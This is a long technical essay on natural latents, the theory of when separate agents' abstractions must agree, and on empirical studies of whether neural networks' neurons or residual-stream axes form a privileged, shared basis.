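Wentworth and David Lorell give the general definition in a mathematical paper of 2025, *Natural Latents*, which has the same short title as Wentworth's essay on dogs and clusters. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations, without necessarily being one of them. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, such as the molecular states of two chunks of gas. A latent Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

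- Mediation: once we know Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. The complete state of the first chunk satisfies mediation, because once we know X₁, observing it again adds no information about X₂. A constant satisfies redundancy, because we can recover it from either chunk. A natural latent must contain everything the parts have in common and nothing else. If pressure is already known, temperature is approximately a natural latent for two chunks of gas at equilibrium.

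Many systems have no interesting natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the parts are independent given the value of that function. Three flips of a coin with an unknown bias fail this test. The flips are independent given the bias, but a single flip can't reveal the bias. If we flip the coin 1,000 times and treat the first 500 flips as one part and the last 500 as the other, each part gives a good estimate of the bias, so it is approximately a natural latent.

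The definition also excludes information that exists only in combinations of parts. If X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips, neither flip alone gives any information about whether they match. Similarly, a single atom of an animal doesn't show whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Wentworth accepts that requiring redundancy across every small part is too strict for most everyday concepts. He would like a condition on what most random samples of the atoms reveal, but the obvious version fails because one can construct variables that reveal a secret when combined in groups but reveal nothing about it individually.

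### Why two natural latents must agree

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent satisfying mediation he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The main step is to show that a latent Λ that satisfies mediation determines any latent Λ′ that satisfies redundancy. Given a value of Λ, the two parts are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself, which is only possible if it is constant. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each satisfies both conditions, so each determines the other and they carry the same information.

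Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could choose that satisfies mediation. Bob could choose X₁ or X₂, since both satisfy mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Let ε_m be the information in bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Λ. Let ε_r be the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after we observe either part. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ divides into what X₁ would resolve and what it would not:

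H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁).

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, and I is mutual information. The last term is at most ε_r. For the other term, adding X₂ to Λ′ can only increase what X₁ reveals, so

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂) ≤ ε_m + ε_r.

Adding the two gives H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_m + 2ε_r, so small violations of the conditions cause only a small failure of translation.

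Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are exactly independent, so ε_m is 0. After seeing one batch, the average uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other is 0.058 bits, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing.

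The winning side is not a natural latent, because it doesn't capture everything the batches have in common. If heads won both batches, 900 heads in one still makes 900 in the other more likely than 600. The bias does capture everything they have in common, but it can't be determined exactly from a finite batch. Rounding it more coarsely helps the batches agree on its value, but the rounded value then captures less of what they share. This trade-off hardly matters for the temperature of a visible amount of gas, but it could matter a lot for a concept that people infer from a few dozen examples.

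The theorem also doesn't limit how hard it would be to translate between the two latents. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a detailed review of Wentworth's programme, illustrate the problem with a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to compute and reversible in principle, but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled variable contains all the information in the original, but not in a form anyone can read. Likewise, if Bob stores the position and velocity of every molecule in a chunk, the temperature is a function of what he stores even if he never computes it. Alice is guaranteed that Bob's model contains her concept as information, but not that Bob has the concept in a form he can use.

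### What re-encoding leaves alone

Within these limits, the result depends unusually little on the choice of coordinates. We can rewrite the latent in any reversible way, for example by replacing temperature T with 1/T, and it remains a natural latent, because both conditions concern only information. We can also re-encode each part separately, however drastically. If we encrypt the state of each chunk of gas with its own key, the functions f₁ and f₂ become more complicated, but they still exist, and the chunks are still independent given the temperature. Arbitrary re-encoding destroyed distances, cosines and straight-line separation on the ladder of changes, but it preserves a natural latent as long as each part stays separate.

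The theory achieves this by leaving out any notion of similarity between values. Suppose three gases are at 100, 200 and 400 kelvin. In kelvin, the middle gas is closer to the coldest, with gaps of 100 and 200. In 1/T, the values are 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0025, so the middle gas is closer to the hottest. The two scales carry the same information, and the theorem applies equally to both. Two agents could therefore share a natural latent exactly and still disagree about which of its values are similar.

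### Categories as conditional independence

Some latents take discrete values, and these let us define a category without relying on closeness or dense regions. We look for a variable that makes an object's features independent once we know it, and that we can infer from each group of features. In Wentworth's example, the variable is whether the animal is a dog, and the groups of features might be its genome and its appearance.

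This criterion can identify a category that closeness misses. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of two kinds, and each member has two features. Within each kind the features vary evenly and independently, between 0 and 1 for the first kind and between 2 and 3 for the second. If each feature is replaced with its rank in the population, scaled from 0 to 1, the first kind fills the square from 0 to 0.5 on both axes and the second fills the square from 0.5 to 1. The squares touch at a corner, so the gap between the kinds is gone, and the population is spread evenly along each axis. But the kind is still an exact natural latent, because either feature alone determines it and the features are still independent within each kind.

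Natural latents can also describe what a category's members have in common. The parts are then animals instead of features, but Wentworth finds that a part can't be a single animal. A particular dog may have three legs, so we can't learn from any one dog that dogs usually have four. He therefore takes each part to be a random set of perhaps a thousand dogs. Two such sets have nearly the same averages, and once we know the averages, we learn little more about one set by looking at the other. The sets need to be random because a set of poodles and a set of greyhounds would agree on much less.

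### The sum and the difference

Changing the parts can remove a natural latent altogether. As an illustration, suppose a container of gas is at either 10 or 20 degrees, with equal probability, and call the true temperature L. Let X₁ be the average of a block of thermometer readings from the left half of the container, and X₂ the average of a block from the right half:

X₁ = L + N₁, X₂ = L + N₂.

The errors N₁ and N₂ are independent and Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Guessing that L is 20 whenever a block's average exceeds 15 is wrong less than one time in a million, so either block reveals L almost perfectly. Given L, only the errors vary, and they are independent. L is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and the blocks share almost exactly one bit.

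Now describe the same data by the sum and the difference:

S = X₁ + X₂ = 2L + N₁ + N₂, D = X₁ − X₂ = N₁ − N₂.

For example, averages of 20.8 and 19.5 become a sum S = 40.3 and a difference D = 1.3. This loses no information, because X₁ = (S + D)/2 and X₂ = (S − D)/2. But L cancels out of D, which contains only noise, so only S now depends on L. The sum and difference of two independent Gaussian errors with equal variance are independent, so S and D are too. Any variable that we could determine from S alone and also from D alone would be independent of itself, and therefore constant, so S and D share no information.

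Apart from uniform scaling, this change of coordinates is a rotation by 45 degrees followed by a reflection, so k-means would find the same clusters before and after. Encrypting each block separately would have destroyed those clusters but left the natural latent intact. Clusters and natural latents are vulnerable to different changes of coordinates, so we can't rank them on a single scale of robustness.

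Running the example backwards creates a natural latent. If S and D were the original measurements, they would have nothing in common, but half their sum and half their difference would share L. The effect does not depend on Gaussian noise, because the ranking construction that spread a population evenly over a cube makes any two continuous parts independent.

Jenner and colleagues made the same objection with two particles that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Each particle's position reveals the sign of the other's. If we describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, this redundancy disappears. Physicists use both descriptions, and it is unclear which variables are the right ones. They add that copying variables or merging several into one can also change what is redundant.

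This is less worrying if the destructive changes of coordinates are unusual. Suppose we have 100 readings of L, with independent Gaussian errors of equal variance, and rotate all 100 axes at random. The errors in the new coordinates are still independent and equal in variance, so L still mediates between the coordinates. The signal from L is also still spread over many coordinates, and the first 50 usually carry between 35% and 65% of it, measured as squared strength. L therefore remains a natural latent over the two halves, although estimating it from either half now requires unequal weights on the coordinates. Only an unusual rotation gathers the whole signal into one coordinate.

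Unfortunately, people often want such a rotation. Principal component analysis, a standard method for simplifying data, takes as its first axis the direction in which the data vary most, which here is the sum of the readings. The centre of mass is useful for a similar reason, since an efficient description contains little redundancy.

### Does locality supply the parts?

The theorem takes the division into X₁ and X₂ as given. Wentworth and Lorell assume the agents can agree on how to make this division. They say they usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, although the mathematics doesn't require this.

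Wentworth replied to the 2023 review that the division comes from physics. Interactions are local, so it makes sense to divide the world into small regions of space and time rather than mix the states of five distant regions, and nothing in an agent's observations would mix them by default. The choice of coordinates inside each region remains open, but it makes no difference. One of the reviewers was not convinced, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their displacements from it seems quite reasonable, though it involves every particle. And even if we allow only local rewriting, many overlapping local changes can together mix distant regions.

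Locality gives a reason to prefer X₁ and X₂ to S and D. A molecule in the left half of the container acts only on its neighbours. A small thermometer on the left measures X₁ directly, whereas computing S or D requires combining two readings. Most simple sensors also measure local quantities, so learners that start from raw observations will tend to start from local parts. But some sensors measure differences. A thermocouple's voltage depends on the temperature difference between its ends, so an observer with one across the container would measure D directly.

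In some physical systems, the local parts are not the simplest ones. In a row of equal weights joined by springs, the position of each weight affects the motion of its neighbours. Physicists usually describe such a row by its modes of vibration, which are patterns of motion that extend over its whole length. In an ideal row each mode evolves independently of the others, so independence favours dividing the row into modes even though locality favours dividing it into weights.

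Even where regions of space are clearly the right kind of part, locality does not determine how large they should be. A gas has a natural latent when divided into cubic millimetres, but not when divided into single molecules. Wentworth says in his slides that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional", which suggests that part of the simplicity comes from a good choice of chunks. Distance matters too, since, as Jenner and colleagues note, the speed of a rotating gear is relevant to someone a few feet away but irrelevant in another galaxy. For the gas, these choices make little difference, because every chunk that contains many molecules and lies well away from the others gives nearly the same temperature. This is good evidence that temperature is natural, but similar evidence has to be gathered for each new domain.

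Locality helps least when the parts are not regions of space. It does not determine how to sort dogs into sets, or whether to treat a text as a series of letters, words or sentences. It also doesn't determine how to divide the coordinates of a neural network's representation, since a rotation can mix them all and they need not correspond to separate places in the world.

### Senses and goals

The parts also depend on the observer. In his written exchange with Wentworth about differing senses, the researcher Martín Soto argued that pressure is useful only to creatures that care about large-scale patterns, and would be useless to someone who cared about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature would still summarise all the information an earlier observation could give about that position. Soto objected that the particles are interchangeable,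 so knowing the pressure doesn't help us locate any one of them. Wentworth answered that we can't simply choose which facts to track. Our measurements have limited precision, and because of chaos, no realistic measurement would let us predict the particle's position better than those three numbers do.

Both seem to be right, but for different choices of X₂. If X₂ is the whole later state of the gas, then pressure and temperature are part of the information it shares with the earlier state. If X₂ is only the later position of one particle in a fixed container, it shares almost no information with the earlier state, and the only natural latent is a constant. Wentworth's three numbers contain all the relevant information in that case too, but only because there is almost none. He allowed for a similar case, in which someone who cares only about the tenth binary digit of a particle's position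 can't do better than guessing and so needs no abstractions.

Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses and perhaps also on its goals. Wentworth agreed, but he expects these differences to shrink as agents become more capable. His model is a game in which players learn the winning condition only near the end, so until then they do best to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools. Soto also raised the case of an AI that develops a goal involving patterns of molecules that mean nothing to people. Wentworth thinks people could understand these patterns once they paid attention to them.

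Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that when systems share abstractions, they do so almost entirely because of similarities between the systems. The essay's example of colour and black-and-white cameras shows how a difference in senses can prevent agreement. Another thought experiment keeps the senses the same and changes the goal. Two systems play a game on a 6 × 6 grid of pixels, which start out randomly black or white and can be flipped one at a time. One system scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the outer rim white and the inner 4 × 4 square black. If each must use a short program, Harwood expects the first to form the categories "top half" and "bottom half" and the second to form "rim" and "middle". A system with unlimited memory could list the right action for each of the 36 pixels without forming any categories.

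Harwood fears that defenders will explain away every such case. They could say that systems converge only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, but then the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions. In reply, Wentworth accepted only one of these conditions, that the systems must interact with mostly the same environment. He expects systems with different senses to converge too, but at a higher level of capability. People cannot see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He also expects systems with different goals and constraints to converge, provided that those goals and constraints reward general capabilities and the systems acquire them. Wentworth said that a failure to converge under those conditions would count against the hypothesis.

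This makes the hypothesis testable in principle, but we would need a measure of general capability that does not count shared concepts. Otherwise one could always say that a system with strange categories was not yet capable enough. The pixel game is a weak counterexample because it requires very little general capability. The theory also would not predict shared categories in this game, because the pixels start out independent and so have no natural latent except a constant. A commenter on the essay adds that if both systems played on the same board, each would need the other's categories to predict the other's actions.

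The game does cause trouble for another of Wentworth's claims, that an agent can reason correctly without natural abstractions only by using enormous amounts of computation or data. "Top half" is correct for the first player and requires little of either, but it comes from the scoring rule rather than from any regularity in the pixels. One could include the scoring rule in the environment, but then natural abstractions would depend on goals after all.

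### Is the set of natural abstractions discrete?

Wentworth's other reply to Harwood was that any environment contains a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. Weaker or more specialised agents use only some of them, and different agents may use different ones, but they all draw from the same set. If so, we should not find a continuous range of concepts between one agent and another. A shared, discrete set would explain how people can learn a word from one or two examples even though they have seen different things.

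No theorem yet supports this claim. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a gear, whose rotational speed ω and temperature T are both redundant because any small patch of the metal reveals them. Any mixture aω + bT is redundant too, so varying a and b gives a continuous family of equally redundant quantities. The mathematics identifies all the shared information but does not determine how to divide it into separate concepts. The 2025 theorem has the same limit, because it treats every reversible rewriting of a latent as equivalent. So if the natural latent has more than one dimension, the theorem does not determine which basis to use for it.

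Wentworth's piston example suggests how an agent's environment might favor one basis over another. Within a single body of gas, nothing favors pressure and temperature over any two independent mixtures of them. But two gases separated by a movable piston reach the same pressure and can still differ in temperature, so they need not share a mixture that includes temperature. If the gases instead exchange heat through a fixed wall, temperature is the quantity they come to share. An agent that met gases in many arrangements would therefore have a reason to represent pressure and temperature separately. This would support discreteness if things in the world are connected in only a few ways, but nobody has proved a general result of this kind.

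It is also unclear how often natural latents occur. A comment on *Natural Latents The Math*, an earlier technical post, describes which properties of environments and agents lead to many of them as an open question. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect agents to use natural latents where they exist. A system with limited memory or bandwidth benefits from the smallest summary that still connects one part of the world to another, and a system that must handle missing or faulty inputs benefits from quantities it can recover from any of several sources. Both reasons plausibly apply to a thermometer network monitoring a gas. It is an empirical question whether training gives a neural network the same incentives, and whether the network then stores such quantities in a form we can find.

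## Single neurons as a privileged basis

Even if a network stores something like the temperature of a gas, the theory of natural latents does not determine which of the network's coordinates to read it from. The obvious candidates are its neurons, each of which supplies one number in a layer's representation. Researchers have described single neurons that seem to respond to curves in images, to punctuation or to the emotional tone of a text. But in some layers, nothing in the architecture gives a reason to prefer single neurons over mixtures of them.

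### When the next layer can undo a rotation

In the tile example, new weights in the next layer cancelled a change of axes. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, state this for a network with two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and no activation function. For any input x and any rotation O,

W₂W₁x = (W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x.

The output stays the same, although each hidden neuron now responds to a mixture of what the old neurons responded to.

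ReLU acts on each neuron separately, replacing negative numbers with zero, so the next layer can't simply undo a rotation applied before ReLU. For example, ReLU sends (1, −1) to (1, 0), and a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), then gives (0, 1). If the quarter turn comes first, it gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

Rotating a layer's hidden vectors before ReLU changes which information ReLU discards, so the next layer can't always compensate with different weights. For example, without the rotation, ReLU maps (−1, 1) and (−1, 2) to (0, 1) and (0, 2), which the next layer can tell apart. A counterclockwise quarter turn changes the original vectors to (−1, −1) and (−2, −1), and ReLU maps both to (0, 0).

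ReLU neurons also leave traces in the function that a network computes. A network with one hidden layer has the form

y(x) = b + Σ vⱼ ReLU(aⱼ·x + cⱼ),

and its derivative jumps by vⱼaⱼᵀ where neuron j switches on. For example, 2 ReLU(x − 1) has a slope of 0 below x = 1 and a slope of 2 above it. Any other network of this form that computes the same function must have a neuron that switches at x = 1, since otherwise it could not produce the corner. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) uses such corners in a proof about networks that represent the same function. A linear layer adds no corners, so the function contains no trace of its neurons. The argument requires the two functions to be identical, however, and separately trained networks only give similar answers on similar data. Whether their neurons match is therefore something to measure.

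### The residual stream, queries and keys

A transformer's layers read from and add to a running vector, called the residual stream, through weight matrices. No activation function acts on the stream itself, so we can rotate it without changing the model's output, provided we also rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Stretching a single axis would change the output, because layers usually rescale the stream to a standard length before reading it.

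Attention allows a larger set of changes, namely any invertible linear map of the keys with a compensating change to the queries. If Λ multiplies every query q and Λ⁻ᵀ multiplies every key k, then

(Λq)·(Λ⁻ᵀk) = q·k.

The query (2, 1) has dot products of 3 and 1 with the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Multiplying the query's first coordinate by 3 and dividing the keys' first coordinates by 3 gives the query (6, 1) and the keys (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1). The dot products are still 3 and 1, but the angle between the keys is now 143 degrees. Dividing the query's first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the keys' first coordinates by 3 instead makes the angle 37 degrees.

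The angle between keys is therefore not a property of the model's function, and Yao and colleagues show that no other fixed way of measuring lengths and angles avoids this problem. Suppose an inner product b between keys kept its value under every permitted change. Multiplying all keys by c is permitted and multiplies b by c², so b must be zero. The permitted changes leave the residual stream as it was, so they give no reason to distrust angles there.

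| Place in the network | Changes that other weights can undo | Does the function fix the axes? | Does it fix angles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons after ReLU | Reordering, and stretching each axis by its own positive factor | Yes, except for their order | No |
| Residual stream | Rotation and uniform scaling | No | Yes |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible linear map | No | No |

The function a transformer computes fixes the axes in one part of the model and the angles in another, but it fixes neither for queries and keys. A method that works in one part may therefore be meaningless in another.

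### Large values on a few axes

If nothing privileges the axes of the residual stream, a model should store each feature in an arbitrary direction. Each of the d coordinates would then carry about 1/√d of a feature's strength, or about 3% when d is 1,280. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues examined a 200-million-parameter transformer with a residual stream of that width. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had outliers, defined as values above 6 or below −6.

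To avoid depending on a threshold, they also measured the kurtosis of the coordinates, which is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean divided by the square of their variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If one coordinate out of 1,280 is 20 times the typical size of the others, the kurtosis rises to about 74. A random direction in a space with many dimensions has coordinates that look like draws from a bell curve, so a stream without special axes should score about 3. The trained model scored far higher, and after a random rotation of its activations it scored almost exactly 3. (A high score shows that the axes are special, but a score of 3 does not show that they aren't. Features whose own strengths follow a bell curve would also produce it.)

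Elhage and colleagues then looked for what was breaking the symmetry. One possible cause was LayerNorm, the usual rescaling step, which subtracts the average coordinate and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. They replaced it with a version that treats all rotated axes alike, and the outliers remained. Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a large one can lose the small number, so a model might perform better by keeping features of different sizes on different axes. But rotating a trained model barely changed its performance.

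They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one, every layer used the same rotation, and in the other, every reading or writing step had its own. Both performed as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of both streams was almost exactly 3. But with the shared rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the layers computed with. With separate rotations, there were only slight signs of them. A transformer therefore doesn't need special axes to work, and the outliers seem to depend on many layers using the same axes.

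This pattern fits the paper's preferred explanation, which is that Adam rescales each weight's update separately. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to (3, 4). Adam divides each component by a running estimate of its typical size, so its initial step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam's initial step is proportional to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike gradient descent's.

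Elhage and colleagues left the direct test to others. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, which also treats all rotated axes alike. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout training with gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same performance.

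This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, at least in a small model, though Caples and Neuhaus list the mechanism as an open question. It is little evidence that the outlier axes are meaningful, since an axis with very large values need not represent anything a person would recognise. They mention only early evidence that learned features line up with these axes.

### Matching neurons across image networks

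The special axes of one network need not correspond to those of another. Two studies in 2023 tested whether separately trained image networks share their neurons, and their results seemed to disagree.

Brown and colleagues first tested whether the axes matter. They trained a convolutional network to 92% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They then applied a random rotation to the first layer just before its activation function, froze that layer and retrained the rest, repeating this for each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error grew about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained, and rotating a later layer did more damage than rotating an early one. This is expected, because a rotation changes which information ReLU discards. The result shows that a trained layer depends on its own axes, but a network trained with the rotation from the start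 could have adapted its weights to it.

They then compared networks trained from different random starting points. For each layer, they found the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the greatest total covariance. If the two networks had the same neurons in a different order, the resulting score would be near 1. It stayed well below that and hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

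The fact that wide networks can be averaged is doubtful evidence that they share neurons. Other researchers had found that averaging the weights of two wide networks loses little accuracy if the neurons of one are first reordered to match the other's. Brown and colleagues found that averaging also does less harm in wide networks without reordering, and even when a trained network is averaged with a random one. Wide networks apparently tolerate noise better, and the other network's weights act as noise.

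Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different method, which can also compare networks of different sizes. Let xᵢ and yⱼ be the responses of single neurons in the two networks to the same images, centred and scaled so that xᵢ·yⱼ is their correlation. The score is the largest possible value of

Σ Pᵢⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ,

where Pᵢⱼ is the weight that pairs neuron i with neuron j. These weights can't be negative, all neurons of one network must receive equal total weight, and the weights add up to 1. For networks of equal size, this is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

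The equal weights prevent a large network from seeming similar to everything. Suppose network X has three neurons, network Y has three others that are uncorrelated with them, and network Z contains copies of all six. If we matched each neuron of X or Y to its best partner in Z, both small networks would match Z perfectly despite having nothing in common. Soft matching also counts the neurons of Z that have no counterpart, so it gives each comparison a score of 0.5.

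Khosla and Williams then gradually rotated one network's representation by applying fractional powers of a random rotation Q, written Q^α, with α going from 0 to 1. If Q turns some plane by 80 degrees, for example, Q^0.25 turns it by 20. Rotation preserves the distances between images, but the soft-matching score fell steadily as α increased. This happened for networks with different random starting points, for two architectures, and for networks trained on different sets of photographs, in both early and late layers.

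The findings are compatible because they rest on different baselines. Khosla and Williams compare neurons with random mixtures of neurons, and show that neurons better match the neurons of other networks. Brown and colleagues compare trained networks with untrained ones, and show that the match is far from complete and that training often does not improve it. Untrained neurons may match well because many respond to simple properties, such as brightness, that any random filter picks up. If so, a weaker match between trained neurons could still be more informative. But together the results rule out the idea that image networks of this kind converge on a single set of neurons.

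Brown and colleagues also increased the match by copying the first few blocks of a trained network into a second one, freezing them, and training the remaining blocks from a new random start. Copying two blocks was enough to raise the match significantly, both in a convolutional network with a residual stream and in a vision transformer. Networks can therefore come to share axes because their early blocks were copied from the same network, whatever the images contain.

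### Moving the axes on purpose

If activation functions create the special axes, moving the function's axes should move the representation with them. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this with a modified form of tanh, a function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Networks normally apply tanh to each coordinate. Bird applied it along other perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on:

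σ(x) = Σ tanh(x·bᵢ) bᵢ.

In two dimensions, tanh applied to each coordinate sends (2, 0) to (0.96, 0). Applied along axes tilted by 45 degrees, it sends the same point to (1.26, 0). The first function maps the plane into an upright square, and the second maps it into the same square rotated by 45 degrees.

Bird trained small networks to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits and small photographs. The training used gradient descent with momentum, random starting weights that favoured no direction, and no normalisation, so that only the activation function favoured particular axes. In the smallest networks, no activation function came before the layer under study, so none could have pushed that layer's representations towards the axes directly. Bird then swept a cone from one axis towards another and measured the share of inputs whose representations fell inside it.

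In the main example, the cone extended about 26 degrees from its centre and covered less than a hundred-millionth of all directions in a 24-dimensional space. Before training it was nearly empty. After training, the number of inputs inside it rose and fell with its alignment with the new axes, and in some planes it contained around 90% of the inputs. Bird repeated the sweep in a similar network, along the standard axes and along random directions, and found only one small peak, which aligned with neither set.

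So these networks settled on the axes that Bird had chosen, though the result wasn't quite uniform. When Bird used one more special direction than there were dimensions, spread evenly around the space, small networks placed their representations between the special directions, while larger ones placed them along those directions. Results with many more directions than dimensions also varied. The activation function determines which directions are special, but apparently not whether representations align with them or fall between them.

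Bird also found directions that seem to have a meaning. Along one of the new axes in a photograph network, ships and aeroplanes gave negative values, while frogs, horses and deer gave positive ones, perhaps because the axis distinguishes open sea and sky from woodland. Bird picked such cases by hand and describes the interpretations as subjective. If they are right, the activation function caused a difference already present in the photographs to line up with an axis. Finding a neuron that responds to the sky would therefore not show that the world itself has a corresponding axis.

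### Twelve language models

Bird's networks and the image networks of 2023 were small. In the newest test, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models from six families, including Mamba, which doesn't use attention. They studied the residual stream, where no activation function singles out the axes. They presented 627 sentences and paired each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another. They chose the pairs using some of the sentences and measured the correlations on others, so that chance matches would not inflate the results.

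The average correlation between Pythia-160M and the other models was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but the correlation was higher on the original axes in all 12 comparisons. A second Pythia-160M trained from another random start matched better, at 0.30, but rotation lowered its score by a similar amount. Sharing an architecture therefore did not noticeably increase the advantage of the original axes.

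This advantage is small compared with what it would be if two models had the same 768 uncorrelated coordinates in a different order. Their score would then be 1 on the original axes and only about 0.12 after a random rotation, because each rotated axis would mix all 768 coordinates. The real scores hardly differ between the original and rotated axes, so most of the observed match must come from something that rotated axes capture nearly as well, probably a few directions in which the sentences vary strongly.

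Outliers could account for part of the difference. If one coordinate's standard deviation is 20 times that of each of the 767 others, it supplies about 34% of the variance on a typical rotated axis. Unless the coordinates have the same scale before the rotation, the outlier makes every rotated axis a worse match for anything unrelated to it, even if the ordinary coordinates have no special meaning. De Varda and colleagues excluded each sentence's first token because its enormous values had inflated the results, which reduces this problem.

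They also compared the models with people and with linguistic features:

| Target | Original axes | After random rotation | Models that favoured the original axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 | 12 of 12 |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | higher by 0.018 | | 12 of 12 |
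| Ratings of how strongly people perceive a word's referent with each sense | higher by 0.054 | | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of a word's emotional tone | higher by 0.032 | | 9 of 12 |

The brain result is the hardest to explain by shared engineering, because brains are not trained with the Adam optimizer. However, the correlations are very low, and each measurement came from a small block of tissue containing many neurons. The result is some evidence that single coordinates in a model resemble local patches of the brain more than random mixtures of coordinates do, but it does not show that they resemble single brain cells.

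For every target, a rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the original axes, and it did much better for the other models and the linguistic features. A single rotation worked about as well for all 16 feature tasks as a separate rotation for each. This is possible because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a rotation can align any few dozen perpendicular directions with the axes. The result suggests that the models encode these features in fairly distinct directions, most of which do not coincide with the original axes.

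De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". To measure how this develops, they compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training, for five model sizes. Before training, the average advantage of the original axes was 0.003, which is not significantly different from zero. By the end it was 0.014, and most of the increase came after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps. The architecture alone can't explain this growth.

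An account based only on the data can't explain it either. If the starting weights and the optimiser favour no direction, every rotated version of a trained residual stream is as likely to arise as the original. Two separately trained models would then match equally well, on average, on original and rotated axes, however similar their learned features. Something in the training must therefore break the symmetry. De Varda and colleagues suggest Adam, possibly in combination with the feed-forward layers, whose neurons do have an activation function. If a coordinate of the stream receives most of its input from a few of these neurons, it may respond to the same inputs they do. *Contravariance Theory* predicts that such neurons will converge, but by itself it predicts no special axes in the stream. One could test this by training pairs of models with gradient descent instead of Adam. If the suggestion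 is right, the original axes should lose their advantage.

De Varda and colleagues report that the original axes come much closer to the best possible match in image and sound networks and in the sensory areas of the brain than they do for language. They suggest that language may require each coordinate to serve more purposes at once. But the image networks apply activation functions on these axes and the residual stream does not, so the networks being compared differ in architecture as well as subject matter.

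### Can a network find the axes of its data?

Sometimes the data do have privileged axes. In a medical table with 100 measurements for each patient, for example, only one measurement might predict the outcome. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) explains why many networks can't take advantage of such axes.

In a network whose first layer connects every neuron to every input, the data enter only through products w·x, where w is the list of a neuron's weights. Gradient descent changes w by multiples of the inputs x, so if we rotate all the inputs, the changes to w rotate with them and every product stays the same. If the starting weights favour no direction, the network makes the same predictions whether it is trained on the original measurements or on randomly rotated inputs, which mix those measurements. Training therefore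 does not favour solutions that lie along a single measurement's axis.

This has a cost. Suppose there are d measurements and m examples for each of them, that the inputs favour no direction, and that the outcome is one measurement plus noise with variance σ². Warmuth and colleagues prove that the average squared error of any such method, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at least

((d − 1)/d) × σ²/(σ² + m).

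On this scale, always predicting zero gives an error of 1 when a typical measurement has size 1. With 100 measurements, 900 examples and noise as strong as the signal, the error is at least 0.099. Methods that favour single inputs can have a far lower error, including gradient descent in a network where each first-layer weight is the product of two parameters.

Adam distinguishes between axes, but in the simple linear problems that Warmuth and colleagues analyse, its path bends away from solutions that use a single input, and it learns the noise before the signal. Deep networks may behave differently. Still, these problems show that an optimiser can privilege a set of axes without making the network any better at finding the axes that matter in the data.

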